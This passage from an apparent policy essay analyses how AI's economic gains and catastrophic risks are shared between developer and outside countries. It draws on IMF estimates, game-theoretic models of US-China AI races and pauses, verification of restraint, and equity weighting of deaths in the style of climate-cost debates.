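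When the gain is military and political power, an outside country can end up worse off. America's allies might be safer if the United States had a large lead in AI, but its adversaries would not be, and even allies would depend more on American goodwill. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, describes how quickly that goodwill can change. Less than two weeks before the June export order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its strongest model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The administration also pressed OpenAI to temporarily limit its newest model.

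The harm such a restriction does to other countries depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is small, a hospital in Jakarta can switch to an open model and lose little. A large and growing gap gives the United States the ability and a reason to keep the best systems to itself.

### Who uses AI in 2026

Usage is a rough guide to who benefits from AI now. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to Microsoft figures in IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The United States ranked 21st, at 33%. The United Arab Emirates reached 70.1% and Singapore 64.3%, while France, Ireland and Norway were close to 50%. A rich country evidently doesn't need to build frontier AI to use it.

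The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 10.6 percentage points in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), to 12.6 points by mid-2026. But use grew at nearly the same rate in both, so a person in the North was about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as a person in the South at both dates. The South, which normally includes China, has far more people, so the mid-2026 figures imply that about two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the South.

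Microsoft estimates these shares from activity on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses it all day. Use in the poorest countries is lower than the average for the South suggests. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The World Bank finds that low-income countries have about 8% of the world's people but less than 1% of ChatGPT use and less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity.

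In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate that AI saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP, based on how people used Anthropic's models between January 2025 and February 2026. Almost all of this value in developing economies comes from a small group of professionals, while in rich countries it comes from a much wider range of occupations. AI use spreads beyond that small group more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. The estimate covers only one company's models, and it values time at the local cost of labour, so an hour saved in Lagos counts for much less than one saved in Los Angeles.

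### Estimates by income group

The most useful estimates of future gains come from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, another IMF working paper. They start with an assumed rise in productivity for a benchmark country and scale it for each group of countries by three factors:

- exposure, the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect
- preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation
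- access to AI technology, which their main scenarios assume is unrestricted everywhere

They then feed the results into a model of the world economy. AI raises American productivity over ten years by 4.3% in the high case and 1.5% in the low case. The last column of the table shows each group's gain in output divided by the world's, which is the group's share of the gain relative to its share of world income.

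| Group | Extra output after ten years, high case | Low case | Gain share ÷ income share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% | 1.4 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.9 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.8 |
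| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.7 |
| World | nearly 4% | 1.3% | 1 |

On these figures the United States, with about a quarter of the world's income, would get roughly 35% of the gain, not far below the 40% in the invented example. China gains less than its technology would suggest because so many of its workers are in manufacturing, where AI helps less in the model. Cerutti and colleagues concede they may be underestimating what AI could do for Chinese robots and machines.

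In another scenario, export restrictions or other barriers halve AI's effect on productivity in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. Those countries lose about one percentage point of output, and the American gain becomes more than three times the gain in low-income countries. Raising every emerging and low-income country to the level of the best-prepared country in its group narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

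The model probably understates the American share, because it treats AI as a rise in productivity and leaves out what firms in Kenya, for example, have to pay Californian companies for the service. It also leaves out unemployment, and it dates from April 2025, well before today's AI systems. The World Bank's more recent scenarios are more ambitious, and in the boldest, global productivity growth rises from 0.8% to about 2.7% a year. But the World Bank assumed the same improvement for rich and poor countries, and called this "especially optimistic" for the poorer ones. It cites two studies for the view that developing economies will gain much less. One of them is the IMF paper, so the World Bank's agreement with the IMF isn't fully independent.

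### If AI replaces most labour

All these estimates treat AI as something people use at work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030, as AI takes over more cognitive work and displaced workers look for other jobs. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Today's adoption figures are a fair guide to which countries would gain in that scenario, but a poor one in the extreme scenario and a worse one in a world where AI does nearly everything.

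Wages make up a little over half of the world's income. If machines do most of the work, that money would go to whoever owns the machines and what they run on, such as chips, power stations, land and minerals. A country that depends mainly on its people's labour would have little to sell. Some countries that don't develop AI could still do well, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has cobalt, and Norway, which has a sovereign wealth fund. But Congo's minerals have not made most Congolese rich so far.

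Nordhaus's figure may not hold in such a world either. Innovators kept so little because rivals copied them, so a company whose AI improves itself faster than anyone can copy it might keep far more. Forethought's argument also relies on factories and know-how abroad, which would matter less if American robots could build replacements at home. Forethought presents wide diffusion only as a hope, and warns in the same essay that superintelligence could leave the United States producing, for example, 99% of the world's output.

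Suppose that happens while the world economy grows a hundredfold. All other countries together would produce about as much as the whole world does today, a third more than they produce now. They would be better off, but they would get only about 0.3% of the gain despite having 96% of the world's people.

### Which countries gain less than they stand to lose

The poorest countries' share of the gain is almost certainly smaller than their share of the loss. If losses are proportional to income, the ratio of their gain share to their loss share is 0.7 on the IMF's figures. If every death counts equally, the ratio is far lower, because low-income countries have about 8% of the world's people and would get well under 1% of the gain. Most of that difference comes from existing inequality, and it shrinks if a dollar counts for more when it goes to a poorer person. Only a large health gain that reached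 poor countries quickly would be likely to reverse the finding.

Most middle-income countries are probably in the same position. India has about 18% of the world's people but, on the IMF's figures, would get around 3% of the gain. China has about a sixth of the world's people and income, and would get slightly less than a sixth of the gain. So, on economic grounds alone, China has no more reason than the global planner to accept a high risk, though its government may also want the military power.

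Rich outside countries such as Norway, Singapore and Switzerland, by contrast, have gain shares above their loss shares on either measure, at least while they keep their access to the best models. So it is wrong to say outside countries in general gain little. But the finding for these rich countries is much less firm, because one decision in Washington could change it.

The size of the gap is uncertain for everyone, because the available estimates of who gains assume weaker AI than the loss shares do. The IMF's high case describes AI that adds about 4% to the world's output in ten years. AI powerful enough to kill everyone would presumably add far more, and the loss shares are for a catastrophe that only such AI is likely to cause.

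## Whether one country's restraint lowers anyone's risk

The risk limits in the earlier examples assume that a country removes the danger by stopping. If a rival would go ahead anyway, the country that stops gives up its gains and still faces the danger. A developer country may therefore run a risk that it would reject if nobody else could build the technology, even when it considers only its own citizens. Persuading one developer to hold back also does nothing for the safety of outside countries if a rival really would go ahead.

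### How a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that later work on AI races usually starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The teams' level of enmity ranges from 0, if they don't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

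When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is as careful as it can be without tempting the second team to overtake it, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70%, and halving the enmity cuts it to 40%. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because teams that know the race is close take fewer precautions.

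In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, so the model doesn't cover governments that fear extinction more than defeat. The results of later models differ mainly in that case.

### Why the shared loss cancels

One answer is that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries that could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The AI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and the leader pays I to deploy it. If it is unsafe, each country loses D. The follower gets a share S of the value, so on average the two countries receive:

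leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country races if leading is better than following. The catastrophe hits a country whether or not that country caused it, so (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels. If the winner takes everything, S is 0 and leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.9 and D = 10, so each country's expected loss from catastrophe is 1. The table shows how valuable the AI must be before each decision-maker goes ahead. The last column adds to Tan's two-player model eight outside countries that each lose 10 in a catastrophe and gain nothing from success.

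| Decision-maker | Goes ahead if V is above | Two countries | With eight outside countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country that expects its rival to deploy | I/π | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| A country with no rival | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| A planner for all the countries | (I + n(1 − π)D)/π, for n countries | 3.33 | 12.2 |

If V is 2, the leader loses 0.2 on average and the follower loses 1. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lose 0.2 than 1, so they race. Including the outside countries brings the world's loss to 9.2 but does not change the racers' calculation.

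The range between the first two thresholds, which Tan calls the "suicide region", widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Doubling D to 20 raises the second threshold to 3.33 and leaves the first at 1.11. Tan infers that even a "warning shot", a limited disaster that showed people how bad things could get, would not slow the race by itself. This goes slightly too far, because the size of the loss cancels but its probability doesn't cancel completely. A warning shot that convinced both governments that π was 0.5 would raise the racers' threshold from 1.11 to 2, since winning is worth less when the AI is more likely to fail.

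### Sharing the prize or charging for the danger

If the follower gets a share of the prize, the racers' threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). In the two-country example, a share of one third raises it to 3.33, the same as the planner's. The general formula for the share that closes the gap is:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

If the share is one half, nobody gains by being first. Tan suggests a treaty version of the windfall clause to achieve this.

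With the eight outside countries included, the share that closes the gap rises to 5/11, or about 0.45. That share removes the reason to be first, but a country that expects its rival to wait still gains by deploying whenever V is above about 4.1, far below the planner's threshold of 12.2. A deal between Washington and Beijing to split the prize could therefore end the race and still leave everyone else exposed. Splitting both the prize and the loss equally among all ten countries would work better, because each country's share of the gain would match its share of the loss. A country with no rival would then wait until V reached 12.2, as the planner does.

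The other remedy is to make the leader pay a penalty on top of its own loss if its AI proves unsafe. To raise the racers' threshold to the planner's, the penalty has to be 2D, or 20, in the two-country case and 100 with eight outside countries. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect it. The leader would instead deposit money in advance and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

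This version is cheaper than Tan's formula implies. The formula's penalty is 20, imposed with a probability of 10%, and a guaranteed forfeit of 2 deters just as well. Including the outside countries raises the forfeit to 10, still a tenth of the corresponding penalty in the formula. Even a smaller deposit would make the leader somewhat more careful. Enforcement is the harder problem, because no regulator has authority over both the United States and China, and a government that expected AI to bring it lasting dominance might willingly give up the deposit.

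### When the fear of catastrophe makes pausing rational

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that the size of the loss does matter if the rival is holding back. In their model for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, each of two countries develops AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of winning, where x is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

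A country gains by accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the product is 2. If c is below 2, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if they had held back. If c is above 2, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma.

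But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is. One accelerating country imposes the full cost on both, so if its rival has already accelerated, a country bears c whether or not it accelerates too. The c term therefore cancels out of its decision, just as D does in Tan's model.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that a large enough loss makes it rational to pause even if the rival races. A country that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a country that pauses never does. Winning safely is worth 1, a catastrophe costs C, and in a winner-takes-all race losing safely is worth 0. The model has four possible outcomes:

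- Preemption, in which both countries race.
- Trust, in which both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Safe Harmony, in which both pause.
- Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give Preemption if C is below 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time moves these boundaries.

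| Evenly matched countries | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A country pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, 15% risk from racing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

(The lower risk also reduces the last boundary because, in this model, a racer gains speed only by giving up safety.)

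A clear lead also helps. If the front-runner would win 88% of the time when both countries behaved alike, it pauses once C is above about 1.4, and the laggard also pauses once C is above 3.6. Between those values only the front-runner pauses, and the result is Subversion.

The 15% figure is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and an older one in which the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. None of these surveys included a question about how much riskier it is to race than to pause. The evidence that governments are becoming more worried is dated. It comes largely from 2023 and 2024 and includes President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

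A bigger problem is that a country that pauses in this model can still build superintelligence first. It does so 18% of the time against an evenly matched rival that races, and it does so safely. This is the only reason its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 15% to about 12%. What Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium is therefore closer to slow and perfectly safe development. If a country that paused had no chance of building superintelligence first, C would cancel and Tan's result would hold again.

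### Whether someone else would cause the catastrophe instead

These models differ mainly over whether holding back reduces the chance of catastrophe or only changes who causes it. Tan assumes the latter and contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't strike either, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait.

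Tan's model becomes more general if the rival deploys anyway with a probability q when the first country waits. In a winner-takes-all race, the first country then goes ahead if V is above

(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

In the earlier example, the threshold is 1.11 if the rival is certain to deploy, 1.67 if q is one half and 2.22 if the rival is certain not to deploy. The outside countries' risk of catastrophe is 10% if the first country deploys and 10% × q if it holds back. Restraint therefore halves their risk if q is one half and doesn't change it if q is 1.

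Neither developer can treat q as fixed, because each country's decision determines the other's q. If the United States races only because it expects China to, and China reasons the same way, their expectations come true only because both countries act on them. Anything that made mutual restraint more likely, including pressure from other countries, would weaken the excuse.

Restraint can even raise the risk if the rival is more careless. Suppose a country believes that its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. The country's threshold in Tan's example falls to zero, so it would deploy an AI worth nothing to it just to deploy first. D no longer cancels, and a larger catastrophe now gives the country more reason to hurry. This is the leadership argument in algebraic form. Each government may believe that its own AI is the safer one, though at most one of them can be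 right.

A country that holds back usually delays AI development rather than giving it up, and a delay can lower the risk even if its rival never stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the risk as depending on how far the most capable AI has run ahead of safety research. A leader that slows down reduces the risk immediately, at least until the follower catches up. When the risk is low, both sides race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable. When the risk is high, all-out racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

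Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an illustration in which one country leads another by six months. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, and to 27% if both pause. On these numbers, nearly all the benefit comes from the leader's restraint.

That result depends on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country has built AI that surpasses the best human experts, perhaps because it can then protect the world from other people's AI. For a mutual pause of 24 months, Gan estimates a 7% risk under that assumption, but 79% if the other country keeps taking its own risks until it has built such AI too. So a pause may only postpone most of the danger, unless the country behind also becomes safer or somebody stops it. Gan also finds that some domestic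 safety rules lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the race and let a less careful follower catch up. All these figures depend on an assumed 75% risk for the leader racing alone, so the differences between them are more informative than their levels.

### Evidence on the lead, verification and intentions

How long a leader can safely wait depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap after the leader stops, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's work, and that contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Nobody has measured the 81% figure, which Gan derived from assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

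Reports differ on the size of the American lead. By October the narrow lead in model performance was the smallest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

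One reason Ahmed gives is a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. If the crackdown slows Chinese progress, that would support Lifland and colleagues, who expect an American slowdown to leave Chinese companies less to copy. But export controls also constrain these companies, so it is hard to tell how much of any Chinese slowdown is due to reduced copying.

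Verification determines whether a country that cheats on an agreement can win the AI race before its rival responds. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate when cheating would benefit a country. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country benefits from cheating only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56% chance is enough. They think tamper-resistant AI chips that report how they are being used could expose cheating fast enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning below 74%, but the design is still a proposal.

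Inspectors would also have to get faster during a pause, because computing capacity would keep growing and a country that broke the agreement could catch up sooner. In Gan's example, the time it needs falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, and a voluntary agreement lasts about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous doesn't necessarily count against monitoring, because their teams learn who is ahead in a race that continues, whereas inspectors would tell each country whether the other had stopped. Trials with deliberately hidden training runs would show whether inspectors could find them in time.

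A rival's intentions are harder to establish, and a promise is weak evidence of them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use dominance in AI to threaten their survival. A government that means its promise today may be much more tempted to break it once it has that power, and a later government may have different aims. Other countries are easier to reassure if they doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or that the United States will achieve it first. China's leaders would have the same problem reassuring Washington.

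If the American lead resembles the one in Gan's example, the United States could stop for two or three months and still be ahead, though by less. If it could see inside Chinese data centres, it would learn something about whether China would hold back too. China's use of its best chips during an American slowdown would be better evidence of that than anything it said beforehand.

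## How to weigh gains and deaths in rich and poor countries

Even if the United States and China could verify each other's restraint, they would still have to decide how much risk is too much. A planner who counts everyone's losses has to add deaths in Niger to deaths in California, and economists usually do this by assigning each death a monetary value. Unless they correct for income, a death in California counts for far more than one in Niger.

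### How income affects the money value of a life

In the earlier example, people who would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death had a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Suppose they earn $60,000 a year. Someone who earns $6,000 and wants to live just as much might pay only $100, which gives $1 million. In general,

value in the poorer country = value in the richer country × (poorer income ÷ richer income)^e.

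The exponent e, the *income elasticity*, is roughly the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1%. It is 1 in this example. The poorer person's figure would be $3.2 million if e were 0.5 and about $320,000 if e were 1.5. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) that e is slightly above 1 outside the United States.

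A low value for preventing a death makes sense when a poor country decides how to spend its own money. If Niger's government paid $10 million to prevent one death on the roads, it would have to close clinics that save many more people. But adding these values up across countries is a problem, because ten deaths in the poorer country then count the same as one in the richer country.

### The dispute over the IPCC's 1995 report

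Economists did this when they estimated the cost of global warming for the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, according to the journalist Fred Pearce's *Global row over value of human life* (1995).

India objected first, in March 1995, when its environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to his counterparts abroad that the procedures were "absurd and discriminatory". In the letter, which is reprinted in Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995), he also objected to converting damage into dollars at market exchange rates, since a dollar buys more in a poor country. He added that developing countries had not caused the problem. At a meeting in Geneva that July, India,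 China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work "contained errors", according to Down To Earth's *The report vn the economic assessment of a global climate change meet*. The economists were not all from rich countries, since one was R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute, who later chaired the IPCC.

The meeting ended in deadlock. Governments would not accept the summary, and the economist David Pearce, who co-wrote the chapter, refused to change it, calling the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He thought a common value might be legitimate but said the IPCC had not asked for one. He also argued that averaging the values would hardly change the conclusions, and that using the highest value everywhere had no scientific basis.

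Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, thought the valuation could decide whether the world acted. By his account, the chapter put the damage from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of world output, while preventing it would cost more than 2%. David Pearce denied that his work was a case for doing nothing.

A British minister told Parliament that governments had approved a revised summary in Montreal in October, with reservations about the unequal values written into it (Hansard's *HC Deb 11 December 1995 vol 268 cc511-2W* (1995)). The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* states that there is "no consensus" on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. It also shows that both men were partly right. Valuing every life at the world average could leave total damage unchanged and only raise the developing countries' share of it. Valuing every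 life at the rich-country level would multiply the total several times, which could easily have reversed the comparison that worried Meyer. So the dispute was as much about the level of the common value as about equality.

In the IPCC's next report, in 2001, *The Use of Average Damages* describes a compromise. For international policies, many analysts apply one average value to all countries, about 1 million euros at the time. The IPCC (2007) described this as a recommendation meant to treat all human beings as equal.

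### How equity weights work

An average value is a special case of a more general method. An *equity weight* is a multiplier that counts a dollar for more when it goes to, or is lost by, a poorer person:

weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^h.

The exponent h measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. It is the same idea as θ in Growiec and Prettner's model. If h is 1, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. The table applies this to the two people above, with e equal to 1 and the richer person's income as the reference.

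| h | Weight on the poorer person's dollar | Weighted value of the poorer person's death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 million |
| 1 | 10 | $10 million |
| 1.5 | about 32 | about $32 million |

In the simplest theory, the value of a statistical life is what staying alive is worth to a person, divided by what an extra dollar is worth to that person. Poor people's figures are low mainly because an extra dollar is worth more to them. The weight restores equality at h = 1 because it multiplies each figure by the worth of an extra dollar, which cancels the division and leaves the worth of staying alive.

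The two deaths count equally only when h equals e. At h = 1.5, the poorer person's death counts about three times as much as the richer person's, and anyone who wants all deaths to count equally should object to that too.

### Weighting AI's gains and deaths

Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner use equity weights in their models of AI catastrophe, but a simple example shows what weights would do.

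A developer country with roughly the American shares would have 4% of the world's people and 26% of its income. Its income per head would be 26/4, or 6.5 times the world average. Everyone else's would be 74/96, or 0.77 times the average, so people in the developer country would be about 8.4 times as rich. In this example, the loss in a catastrophe is counted in deaths, and half of AI's gain goes abroad.

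Without weights, and with e equal to 1, each country's share of the loss equals its share of income. The developer gets 50% of the gain and bears 26% of the loss. A country's risk limit is the planner's limit times the country's share of the gain divided by its share of the loss, so the developer would accept about 1.9 times (50/26) the risk that the planner would.

If h is 1 and a foreign dollar counts as 8.4 dollars, then of every 100 units of gain, the 50 at home still count as 50 and the 50 abroad count as about 422. The developer's share of the gain falls to 50/472, or 10.6%. Of every 100 units of loss, the 26 at home still count as 26 and the 74 abroad count as 624, so the developer's share of the loss is 26/650, or 4%, the same as its share of the world's population. The developer's limit is now 10.6/4, or 2.7, times the planner's.

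If a tenth of the gain goes abroad, the unweighted ratio is 90/26, or 3.5. With weights, the 10 units abroad count as 84, so the developer's share of the gain falls to 90/174, or 51.6%, but the ratio rises to 12.9.

Weights therefore make foreigners' gains count for more, as well as their deaths. The two effects nearly cancel when half the gain goes abroad, but the effect on deaths is much larger when little of it does. The next table gives the limits, assuming that the planner's limit without weights is 10%.

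| Gain going abroad | Developer's limit | Other countries' limit | Planner's limit without weights | Planner's limit with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 1.4% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 19% | 6.8% | 10% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 7.7% | 10.8% | 10% | 10.7% |

Weighting doesn't change the developer's own limit, because the same weight multiplies the developer's gains and losses. It does change the planner's limit, which in this example is an average of the countries' limits. Weighting makes each country count in that average in proportion to its population instead of its income. So the planner becomes more cautious when poorer countries want more caution than the developer, and less cautious when they want less. The last row could describe an AI whose main product was cheap medicine for poor countries.

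In the example, everyone outside the developer country is equally rich. If most of the foreign gain went to Norway and Singapore and little to Niger, the weighted planner would be more cautious than the table suggests.

### What weights do to the social cost of carbon

Climate economists have used equity weights for decades, and the effect can be very large. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) recalculated the social cost of carbon with American income as the reference and h at 1.4, the value American officials had suggested, and it rose nearly eightfold. Values of h between 1 and 1.5 multiplied it by about four to ten, and h = 2 multiplied it by more than 25. The increase is large because most of the damage falls outside the United States and nearly every foreign loss gets a weight above one, since the median American is richer than about nine-tenths of the world. At h = 1.4, a country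 with a third of American income gets a weight of almost 5.

Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, found a much smaller effect with a different calculation. Lang looked for the best carbon price for the whole world, rather than the value of the damage from one more ton, first ignoring inequality and then counting everyone's welfare equally. Counting welfare equally raised the best uniform price by only about 15%. When rich countries could have higher prices than poor ones, total emissions fell by 21%. The uniform price rose mainly because of Africa, which has the highest damage from an additional ton and the fastest population growth. Africa would choose a price more than twice as high as the United States would.

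The two results concern different policies. An American rule on power stations costs mainly Americans and prevents damage mainly to foreigners, so the weights almost entirely favor the rule. A worldwide carbon price also costs poor people money, and the weights apply to that cost too. Restraint on AI is more like the worldwide price, since foreigners would lose some of the gains, so the eightfold figure doesn't imply that a planner should be eight times as careful about AI.

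### The reference income and Negishi weights

Prest and colleagues compare choosing a reference income to choosing a unit of measurement. Suppose a rule costs Americans $100 and prevents $30 of damage in a country with a tenth of their income, and h is 1, so a dollar counts ten times as much there. With American income as the reference, the cost is $100 and the benefit $300. With the poorer country's income as the reference, the cost is $10 and the benefit $30. The rule passes in both cases because the benefit is three times the cost.

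It fails only if somebody compares the weighted $30 with an unweighted $100. This mistake is easy to make because a published figure for climate damage depends on a reference income, while the costs in a budget don't. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, found that weighted estimates can differ a hundredfold depending on whose income is the reference. In the AI example the reference doesn't matter, since changing it multiplies every gain and loss by the same number.

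Many climate models use *Negishi weights*, which do the opposite of equity weights. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare gives the outcome of competitive markets, as long as the weights are higher for the rich, to whom an extra dollar matters less. If h is 1, someone with ten times the income gets ten times the weight, which exactly cancels the greater worth of a dollar to the poorer person. Moving money from rich to poor then can't increase the weighted total.

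Lang explains that modellers wanted Negishi weights because maximizing the unweighted sum of everyone's welfare would require huge transfers from rich countries to poor ones. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang considered such transfers politically unrealistic when they built their regional climate model in 1996. Negishi weights prevent the transfers and produce one carbon price for all countries, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in money. But as the economist Elizabeth Stanton has objected, these models treat a dollar as mattering less to richer people when comparing generations but not when comparing countries.

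Negishi weights are defensible for forecasting what markets will do, but much harder to defend for advising governments on what they should do, because they make a rich person's welfare count for more. Lang likens the result to "one dollar, one vote", and equal weighting to something close to "one person, one vote". The unweighted planner in the AI example also counts every dollar equally, though Negishi weights don't appear in the calculation.

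### Government practice in 2026

Germany goes furthest in using equity weights. Its federal environment agency has recommended them for climate damage since 2007, with German income as the reference, so it values damage everywhere as if the whole world were as rich as Germany (Umweltbundesamt's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*). The agency recommends valuing the damage from a ton emitted in 2026 at 350 euros if people alive today count for more than future generations, and at 1,000 euros if all generations count equally (Umweltbundesamt's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten*, 2026).

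Britain weights gains by income mostly when comparing people within the country. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the official guide to judging public spending, officials may multiply a group's gains by the ratio of the national median income to the group's, raised to the power 1.3. A pound for a household with half the median income then counts as about £2.46. Officials must also show the unweighted figures. They should consider effects on "UK society", and include foreigners' costs and benefits when the proposal is for overseas aid. A British decision to host a dangerous AI project would not obviously count as overseas aid, so officials might not have to include its costs to foreigners.

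American agencies could use weights for just over a year. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis, to permit weights with h at 1.4. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration did the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, a former official recalls in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). The Trump administration restored the 2003 version of the circular in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Trump had already ordered agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon (Kemp and Van Doren, *How Should We Value the Future?*, 2025), so the government has no current figure to weight.

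### Why poorer people might accept more risk

The ministers who asked the UN for more AI may have been taking a reasonable view of risk. In the formula used earlier for θ = 2, consuming C times the bare minimum has a value of 1 − 1/C. If AI doubled everyone's consumption, the value for people at twice the minimum would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, so they would accept a chance of death of up to 0.25/0.75, or 33%. For people at 20 times the minimum, the value would rise only from 0.95 to 0.975, and their limit would be 2.6%. The richer group would accept less risk because they already have most of the value that consumption can provide and would lose all of it by dying.

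An obvious objection is that the formula makes a poor person's life hardly worth living. If we add 1 to the value of everyone's life, for friendship and everything else that money doesn't buy, the limits fall to 14% and 1.3%, and the poorer group still accepts about ten times the risk.

Evidence on what people actually pay for safety supports a much weaker effect. If e is exactly 1, the value of a statistical life is the same multiple of income everywhere, so rich and poor people accept the same small risk for the same percentage gain. If e is 1.1, someone with a tenth of the income accepts about 26% more risk. But on the IMF figures, low-income countries gain half as much from AI as the United States, in percentage terms, so their people would still accept only about 0.6 times the risk that Americans would. Poverty is a good reason to take risks for growth only if that growth reaches the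 poor.

This evidence is also weak. No one has observed what people in Niger would pay to avoid human extinction. The evidence comes from ordinary hazards, such as dangerous jobs, and much less of it comes from poor countries than from rich ones.

### Objections to weights, and counting lives instead

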